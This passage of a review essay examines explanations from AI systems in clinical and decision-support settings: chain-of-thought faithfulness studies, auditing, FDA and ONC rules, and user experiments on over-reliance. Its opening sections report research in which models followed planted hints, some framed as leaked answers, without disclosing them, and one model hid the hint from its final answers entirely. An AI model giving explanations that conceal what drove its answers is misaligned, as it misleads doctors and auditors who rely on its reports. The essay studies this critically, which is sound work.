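Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when models switched their answers after receiving a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reported much higher rates for 12 models with publicly available parameters. Across 10,276 switched answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint as a basis for the answer 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young attributes the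 difference between the studies partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention. A second way of classifying the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so any single figure should be treated with caution.

The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, to 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. The professor's opinion is closest to ordinary medical practice, where a referral letter may mention the diagnosis another doctor suspects.

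Many newer models write out long reasoning before the answer that the user reads. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found that the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor who saw only the final answer would therefore be less likely to learn about the hint than the overall faithfulness rates suggest.

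*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models were right 86 to 92% of the time without hints. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

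Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out one reasoning step at a time and reran the model. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which suggests that many steps were not needed to reach it. However, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere. If two steps both mention a fever, removing either one may change nothing even if the fever was decisive.

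*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way an unmentioned hint could influence the answer, through a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. For example, a hint that a patient has pneumonia might lead a model to write about the patient's cough and fever and leave out the clear X-ray. The cough and fever would have contributed to the diagnosis, but the explanation would omit why the model focused on them.

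None of these tests covered GPT-4's explanations in the radiology experiment, and the medical tests used multiple-choice questions rather than typed diagnoses. The rates also vary too much between models to apply to newer ones. But Spitzer and colleagues accept that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning.

### Checking an answer and auditing a model

A doctor can use an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. Suppose a model diagnoses a harmless fatty tumour in the kidney and explains that the mass contains fat. The radiologist can look for fat on the scan. Finding it supports the diagnosis, even if the model took its answer from a referral letter, while not finding it is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. To support the diagnosis, the stated facts must be true and distinguish it from the alternatives, and the doctor has to check them.

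Even accurate statements can mislead if the model has selected them to fit its answer. The radiologist therefore also needs to look for evidence the explanation leaves out, which is harder than confirming what it includes.

An auditor has a different question, such as whether the model copies the diagnosis in the referral letter or treats patients differently according to their insurer. A plausible medical explanation that never mentions the letter or the insurer doesn't rule this out, because the planted-hint tests show that models can use information without mentioning it. Explanations can still help an auditor detect an improper influence. If a model mentioned the influence in 25% of the answers it affected, an auditor who read enough of them would probably find it. But finding no mention would not show that the influence was absent, since the model might mention it at a rate close to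 zero, as GPT-OSS-120B did in its final answers.

The auditor would do better to change the suspected influence and see whether the diagnosis changes, as researchers do with planted hints. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor also needs to measure how often diagnoses change when the records stay the same. Suppose the auditor runs the same 1,000 patient records twice and 30 diagnoses differ. If 80 differ when only the insurer's name changes, the name almost certainly affects some of the diagnoses, whether or not any explanation mentions it.

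## Explanations in clinical practice and the US rule that relies on them

A radiologist who checks an AI's stated reason against the scan does roughly what US law expects of professionals who use certain medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise doctors from regulation as medical devices, provided doctors can review the basis of the advice. Exempt programs avoid rules that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demand evidence that a device is safe and effective. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to explain their software.

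### What the law and the FDA require

The U.S. Code sets four conditions. The software must not be intended to analyse medical images or signals, such as those from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health care professional's decisions or recommend decisions to them. Finally, it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

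This last condition is about what the software is meant to do, so on a literal reading a program could meet it even if hardly any doctors looked at the explanation. The government can bring a dangerous program back under the device rules, but it must first find that serious harm is reasonably likely, publish its evidence and give the public at least 30 days to comment.

The current official interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. To meet the review condition, it recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should also list the inputs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the program, including the data and the results of clinical studies. With each recommendation it makes, the software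 should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

Most of this information describes the program as a whole. The FDA does not prescribe an explanation method such as SHAP, but it expects some account of the individual case. One of its examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the review condition because the doctor cannot see exactly what information it considered, how independent the test data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

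Software that analyses images cannot be exempt, whatever explanation it gives. That excludes nearly all the AI in the clinical experiments described so far, including the programs for chest X-rays, moles, brain tumours and fetal scans. A program that uses a radiologist's written report or a single blood-glucose result can still qualify, but not one that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because the FDA treats those readings as a pattern.

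Software for urgent decisions also fails, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same program estimated the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

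### An invented program for preventing blood clots

Suppose a company sells a program to surgeons planning hip replacements. It uses the patient's age, weight, medical history and latest kidney test to rank three ways of preventing blood clots after the operation. For one patient, it estimates the risk of a clot at 4.0%, compared with 2.0% for an average patient. It attributes 1.6 percentage points of the difference to a previous clot and 0.6 to weight, and subtracts 0.2 for age. It also warns that the patient's kidney test is missing, and links to a plain account of how the company developed and tested the program.

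This program would probably be exempt. Small changes could alter that:

| Change to the program | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It also analyses an ultrasound image of the leg | A device, because it analyses an image |
| It reads the radiologist's report of that ultrasound instead | Still exempt |
| It warns staff that a patient may have a clot in the lung now | A device, because the decision is urgent |
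| It gives its advice directly to patients | A device, because the user is not a professional |
| It hides its inputs and test results | A device, because the surgeon cannot review the basis |
| It recommends only one treatment | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |

The exemption depends on users being able to judge the basis for a recommendation once they have seen it. The surgeon can easily confirm that the patient has had a clot before, but would need data on thousands of patients to judge whether that should add 1.6 points to the risk rather than 0.5. The FDA expects users to have enough time and training, but its definition of a health care professional includes practical nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers as well as physicians.

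Doctors can realistically review a program's advice independently when it applies a published guideline, because they can compare the advice with the guideline. Many of the FDA's examples of exempt software apply such guidelines. With a machine-learning model, there may be no such source to check. Doctors can check the inputs and consider whether the reasons sound sensible, but the experiments with melanoma and chest X-rays give little reason to think these checks expose bad advice. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but clinicians also followed wrong advice in online experiments, where no patient was waiting for treatment.

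*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested a program closer to the exempt kind, which uses vital signs, blood tests and similar data to help decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three professionals considered five invented patients with only the program's score, then five others with a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. The explanations did not significantly change their trust, their satisfaction or how well they felt they understood the program.

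Each set of five included one patient whom the program wrongly discharged, because it considered only COVID-19 and the patient had a complication of cancer treatment. A doctor might catch such an error from a clear statement of the program's purpose, but not easily from a chart of the inputs, because the model never considers the complication. This part of the FDA's advice could therefore be more useful than the attributions. Slightly more of the professionals wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was (22 of 23) than which features had contributed to it (20 of 23).

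### The label that health-record software is losing

A separate federal rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), requires hospitals' software suppliers to disclose much of the same information. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Since January 2025, a certified system that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) calls these "source attributes", and they include who developed and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also lists how often the developer checks that the tool remains valid and fair.

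Source attributes describe the model as a whole rather than explain its advice about one patient. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

ONC proposed abolishing the requirement in December 2025 and finalised the change on 26 October 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the obligation to supply the 31 attributes ends on 28 December 2026, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination.

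Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not bedside doctors. This is a good objection, because those staff have time to compare a developer's promises with a tool's results. Hospitals can still demand the information in a contract, but small ones may find it harder to get than large ones.

Nonalgorithmic says that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for many tools outside the FDA's device review. That slightly understates what remains, since a program must still let professionals review its basis to avoid counting as a device. However, developers can treat their software as exempt without the FDA's approval, so a poor explanation may go unnoticed.

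### Why explanations go unused or mislead

ONC's remark that clinicians rarely opened the labels fits what researchers have heard about explanations of individual recommendations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 16 doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed complicated or redundant. Others misunderstood them, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In a follow-up with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones.

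The explanation a doctor does read may depend on the method that produced it. Suppose a simpler clot program adds 10 points if a patient has had a clot, has cancer, or both. For a patient with both, removing the previous clot leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removes one input at a time gives the clot an importance of 0. A method that adds one input at a time to a healthy reference patient gives the clot 10. The clot's Shapley value is the average of the two, 5. All three answers are faithful to the program, but a doctor who saw only one might think the previous clot was irrelevant, decisive or half the reason for the score.

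An accurate explanation of a model can also mislead doctors about a disease. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues, describes models trained on hospital records that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more intensively. An explanation that listed asthma as lowering the risk would describe the model accurately, but a doctor who took it as a medical reason might send a vulnerable patient home.

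Clinicians may also want help deciding what to do with a program's output. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it in their own work. For the clot program, that might mean telling them when to repeat the kidney test or ask a haematologist. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. A sample of 16 people is too small to show how common these views are.

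### Trust and the quality of the evidence

Explanations can still make software more attractive to the people who use it. In a vignette study of 275 health professionals in Spain, a system's explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for its stated accuracy. If this carries over to real purchases, a company could gain more trust by adding explanations than by improving its model. However, the comparison depends on how large a difference in accuracy the vignettes described, and trust in a described system may not predict what someone does with a real one. By contrast, the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours trusted the AI more when they learned how accurate it was, but not when they used its heat maps.

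Much of the evidence for explanations in medical AI consists of favourable opinions. In the imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues, 20 of the 22 studies that measured practical usefulness reported positive results, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. Few studies tested safety, and in one of those, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong AI answers.

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. A major reason was the small number of clinicians in each study. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk and required at least 20 for a low-risk rating, but the median study had ten. The reviewers admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A small study is not necessarily biased, but its results are more likely to reflect the habits of a few doctors.

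The better studies are also less encouraging about diagnosis. One of the eight is the neurosurgeon experiment, in which heat maps had no significant benefit beyond the AI's predictions. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, which made the system harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy. In a third, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps but did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. That study is better evidence about whether doctors use AI at all than about heat maps in particular, but it is the only one of the eight to test explanations live in patient care.

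In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed a broader set of 140 studies and were more positive about explanations. Of the 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. Some studies found both. Only four of the 26 studies about choosing or planning treatment measured what happened to patients.

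### Validation instead of explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors should not depend on explanations of individual cases. One reason is that a doctor reading a heat map has to guess what in the coloured area affected the model's output. The explanation also has no known error rate, so a doctor who uses it to check the model is relying on a second tool that may be less well tested than the model.

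Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would instead rely on thorough validation, which means testing the model on new patients, including patients from other hospitals and different groups. Similarly, doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, even though they don't fully know how. The researchers would keep explanations for developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

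Validation might show that a model is right for 90% of patients over 80, but it cannot show whether a particular patient belongs to the other 10%. An explanation is supposed to help doctors judge this, but the clinical experiments provide little evidence that it does. The case for using validation to decide how far to rely on a model in general is therefore strong.

Validation can miss errors that a readable model reveals. The asthma pattern could pass validation at every hospital, as long as they all treated asthma patients intensively. The prediction would become dangerous only when doctors acted on it and gave those patients less care. A randomised trial of the model in use might reveal the problem, but only after harming someone. Caruana and colleagues could see it beforehand because their model, like the one in Amsterdam, had readable curves. This supports giving explanations to developers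 and medical experts who inspect a model before hospitals use it. A busy doctor who sees "asthma: lower risk" for one patient is much less likely to work out what went wrong.

Consent can also depend on knowing what a program is designed to maximize. If a program ranks cancer treatments by five-year survival, a patient who cares more about staying independent needs to know that before agreeing to the top-ranked treatment. Accuracy figures don't include this information. A sentence about the program's aim, together with the risks and benefits of each treatment, would be enough, and a list of Shapley values would add little.

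Accountability also concerns the individual case. A model's 90% success rate does not show that it was reasonable for a doctor to follow its bad advice for a patient with an obvious allergy. The European rights to an explanation likewise apply to particular decisions, so validation results alone would not satisfy them. Investigators need to know what information the program received, which version was running and what the doctor did next. With these records, they can rerun the program with changed inputs, as an auditor would.

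Records of what reviewers did can expose problems even without an explanation. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Many approvals thus depended on human review, although the AI was not necessarily wrong each time, since a cautious system may pass doubtful cases to people on purpose.

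These replies justify using explanations for particular tasks, but validation is still the better basis for relying on a tool day to day. Explanations shown to doctors should also be validated, by comparing doctors' decisions with and without them. The end of ONC's label makes either approach harder, because its 31 attributes included how developers had validated their tools.

### Reviewing an AI that is usually right

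Critical evaluation is harder to define when the AI is much better at the task than its user. Suppose that on very hard cases, an AI diagnoses correctly 83% of the time and a generalist physician 36% of the time.

If the physician reviewed the AI's answers to 100 of these cases, and the two made mistakes independently, only the AI would be right in about 53 cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in about 6 (0.17 × 0.36). A perfect reviewer, who switched to their own diagnosis in only those 6 cases, would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to 89. A reviewer who always chose their own diagnosis would lower it to 36.

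The physician needs a strong reason to switch. Suppose the AI's explanation mentions a symptom that the patient does not have. Switching on the basis of this warning sign improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{only the physician is right})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{only the AI is right})}>\frac{0.83\times0.64}{0.17\times0.36}\approx 8.7$$

The sign would have to be nearly nine times as common in cases where only the physician is right as in cases where only the AI is right. On easier cases, if the AI were right 80% of the time and the physician 47%, it would have to be about 4.5 times as common. An explanation that merely sounds odd is unlikely to be that reliable a sign.

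The US exemption covers only software that professionals are not meant to rely on primarily, but in this example, a physician who relied primarily on their own judgement would be wrong far more often than one who followed the AI. It seems better to regulate software this accurate as a device, with evidence that it works, than to exempt it on the grounds that physicians can second-guess it.

The physician can still make useful checks without being the better diagnostician. They can check that the AI has the right test results, that it was validated on similar patients, and that nobody has left out something important, such as last week's chemotherapy. They can also consider what would happen if the diagnosis were wrong. If the AI recommends a risky operation and its explanation cites a symptom the patient denies having, the physician can delay choosing between the two diagnoses, since a further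 scan or a second opinion might settle the matter before anyone operates.

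## Puzzles, logic questions and explanations that can be checked

If an AI's explanation cites a symptom, a physician can check it by asking the patient. Few explanations are that easy to check, and in medicine the right answer may be uncertain. Puzzles and logic questions have definite answers, which makes them useful for studying when people notice an AI's mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used both in three experiments with science and technology students, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*.

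### Showing the prediction before the explanation

In the first experiment, 27 people tried to solve up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants had to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Right answers earned them more money.

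For half of the experiment, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers and explained them in prose. For the other half, DCNet, a neural network designed for such puzzles, gave the answers, and the explanations were heat maps. These showed how much DCNet's output changed when parts of the image were covered.

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
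| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's predictions made people more accurate but no more confident, while its explanations raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. However, confidence rose by only 0.2 points, and because the explanation always came last, people may have become surer simply from looking at the puzzle a third time. Everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which can itself change how people use advice.

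The researchers told participants that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time, roughly twice their own rate, but participants still often kept their own answers. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they had been most confident.

### Four ways of presenting the AI's answer

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 people, who each solved ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a language-model explanation, a heat map, or the probability that DCNet gave each of the eight options. The researchers chose six puzzles that the AI got right and four that it got wrong.

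People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among the four kinds of support were not significant, and no group did clearly better than the AI alone, at 60%.

Participants recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%) with language-model explanations and 30 of 80 (37.5%) with probabilities, but the differences across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The groups also saw different mistakes, because Claude supplied the answers that came with prose, DCNet supplied those that came with probabilities, and the researchers selected puzzles to suit each model. Claude's mistakes may have been on harder puzzles or may have looked more plausible.

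A simple rule did better than any of the groups. It accepted DCNet's answer if the highest probability was more than 10 percentage points above the second highest, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. When Cohen and colleagues applied this rule to the group that had seen the probabilities, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule accepted 114 of DCNet's 120 right answers, while participants accepted 91. When DCNet was wrong, the rule still gave the correct answer in 25 of 80 cases, compared with 30 for the participants. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that people did not fully use, although ten puzzles are too few to show that the rule would work as well elsewhere.

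An earlier version of the paper described a "persuasion paradox", in which prose explanations make people more confident and more reliant on an AI without improving their decisions. It also said that language-model explanations did worse than probabilities on the puzzles. The current version emphasises that the formats did not differ significantly on the puzzles and that the best kind of support depends on the task. This is a fairer reading of the puzzle results, and it fits better with the third experiment, in which prose explanations worked well.

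### Logic questions

The third experiment used ten questions that ask people to reason about short arguments, taken from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again arranged for six of the ten to be right. Of the four groups of 20 people, one saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 and another saw explanations based on a commercial preparation guide.

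| | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Error recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language-model explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the language-model explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and more accurate than the AI alone. Of their 24-point advantage over people who saw only the AI's predictions, 16 points came from accepting more of its right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. By contrast, radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations improved almost entirely by accepting more right answers.

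The evidence on error recovery is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports the same test statistic for both, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is statistically significant. The group with language-model explanations recovered from 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 for the prediction-only group. If these decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but each person made four of them, so the evidence is weaker than that.

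The AI's 60% accuracy was also the researchers' choice. If the AI were right in a share *a* of cases, and people followed and corrected it at the same rates as in the experiment, they would outperform it only if

$$0.892a+0.475(1-a)>a$$

which means that *a* must be below about 81%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87%, so their changes would do more harm than good.

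Prose explanations may have suited the logic questions better than the puzzles. The earlier version of the paper argues that people had to translate a verbal explanation of a puzzle into shapes, whereas a logic question is already in words. But the explanations also differed in content, because the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option, while Claude explained only the option it had chosen. Someone answering a logic question could therefore compare the reasons for and against each option, and might notice that ChatGPT-5 gave a poor reason for rejecting the right one.

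DCNet's probabilities came from its numerical outputs and were often spread over several options. ChatGPT-5 wrote its probabilities on request, and it often gave its chosen answer a very high one whether or not that answer was right. This probably explains why probabilities were of so little use on the logic questions.

### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that some explanations help and most do not because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. They compare this with problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match may require an enormous search, but you can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

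A person can check a proposed path through a maze by following it. Most explanations in XAI experiments do not allow this kind of check, because knowing which words or measurements influenced a prediction does not establish whether it is right.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those tests people did just as well with only predictions and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes this division less impressive. They also classified the written reasons for LSAT answers in an earlier experiment as not allowing verification, which makes the success of ChatGPT-5's explanations harder to fit into the theory.

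One of Fok and Weld's examples suggests a way to reconcile the two. An AI recommends the nearest of three exits from a maze. If it shows only the shortest path to that exit, the user still has to measure the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help. ChatGPT-5's comments on every option resemble showing all three paths. But the expert explanations also came from a set that included reasons for the wrong options, so covering every option may not be enough. A direct test would give people the same model's reasons either for every option or only for the one it chose.

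Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, put more emphasis on effort. They propose that people weigh the cost of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified form, a person checks if

$$p\,b>c$$

where *p* is the chance that checking will turn a wrong answer into a right one, *b* is the value of a right answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. If a right answer is worth 10 cents and this chance is 20%, checking is worth up to 2 cents of effort. If the chance is 1%, it is worth only a tenth of a cent. A more accurate AI therefore gives people less reason to read its explanations, even if a rare mistake would be serious.

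The researchers tested their idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help in mazes of any size, since following them took about as much work as solving the maze. Over-reliance fell further when the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and when people were paid more for right answers. People were also willing to give up more pay for the AI's help when the maze was harder or the explanation simpler.

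These results support the idea that people check more when checking takes little effort and is worthwhile. However, only one exit in each maze could be reached, so any path to a wrong exit had to break the rules. An explanation for a wrong diagnosis may have no such visible flaw, since every fact it cites may be true.

The theory also doesn't fully account for the results on the visual puzzles. A rule such as "each row has one more triangle than the last" is easy to check against the complete rows, so a clear statement of the rule should have helped. Perhaps Claude's explanations were hard to follow, or its wrong rules fitted most of the grid. To find out, researchers could time people solving some puzzles and checking explanations of others, then use the times to predict which explanations will help before testing them.

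As with the physician reviewing a more accurate AI, even perfect checking has a limit, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. By the same calculation, which Fok and Weld also use, someone who spotted every mistake would have solved about 70% of the visual puzzles (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.246). That person's error recovery rate would have been only about 25%, so the low rates in that experiment do not necessarily mean that people failed to notice the mistakes. In the mazes, people were right 83.5% of the time in pilot tests, so perfect checking could have raised accuracy to about 97%. Explanations that expose mistakes are therefore most useful to people who can do the task themselves but would rather not do it every time.

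### Long tasks and unclear ones

A large maze is hard because it takes a long time, though anyone patient enough will find a definite answer, while other decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, with 200 people and online biographies like those in Schoeffer and colleagues' fairness experiment.

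Participants chose each person's profession from five options. An AI made a prediction, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The researchers selected 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and scored how difficult each was by how much people disagreed about it without AI:

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. *d* is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if 60% choose "teacher", and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

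On easy biographies, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw highlights. This benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions. The change with difficulty was significant for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118). With only 14 biographies, a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on these results.

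In the maze experiments, by contrast, explanations helped only with the hardest mazes, because a highlighted path shortens a long search. Zhang and colleagues point out that reading a biography takes about the same effort whether or not the profession is obvious. A highlighted word does not help someone choose between two plausible professions, though it may look absurd to someone who already knows the answer.

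The results still do not fit the effort-based account perfectly. If people can easily make a decision alone, an explanation saves them little effort and should not matter much, as in the small mazes. Zhang and colleagues expected no effect on easy biographies. Their results suggest that users need enough knowledge to recognise a bad reason, as well as an easy way to check it. This is discouraging for medical uses, where doctors most want help when the diagnosis is unclear.

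### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Someone who does not know an answer can still check it against another source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this with chatbots. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both, and some with neither.

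| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, while sources without explanations made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. When explanations came without sources, participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7.

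Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Readers can find a contradiction without knowing the right answer, but most people still accepted the wrong one. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.

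Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users of an ordinary chatbot cannot assume.

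People looked at evidence much more often when it was on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to imagine they were publishing fact-checks. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

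One group saw only the verdict and the level of certainty. Two others also saw a prose explanation, either of the verdict or of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither type of explanation made a significant difference. But 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them.

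Some people evidently used the explanation instead of the evidence. This did not significantly increase their use of wrong verdicts, perhaps because many still read at least one document. Warren and colleagues did not include a group without access to evidence, so the experiment didn't measure how much the documents helped. Besides the effort of opening a source, it differed from Kim and colleagues' experiment in that participants had the role of fact-checkers and the researchers had told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

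### Where nurses look when an AI explains itself

Explanations can also draw attention away from what users need to check the advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts. The software suggested six changes to a schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off. Participants accepted or declined each suggestion, once with short explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing" and once without.

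When the advice included reasons, participants spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on it, up from 18.8% without them. The median for the schedule itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Some of this shift is unsurprising, because the reasons added text to read. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without the reasons, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed.

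Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. But an explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing" gives the purpose of a change without showing that the change is good. A manager would still have to check the schedule for shifts with too few experienced nurses. The study did not measure whether participants accepted good suggestions and declined bad ones, so it is unclear whether looking less at the schedule did any harm. Adding deliberately bad suggestions would show whether managers who spend less time on the schedule also miss more mistakes.

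## Asking users to decide before they see the advice

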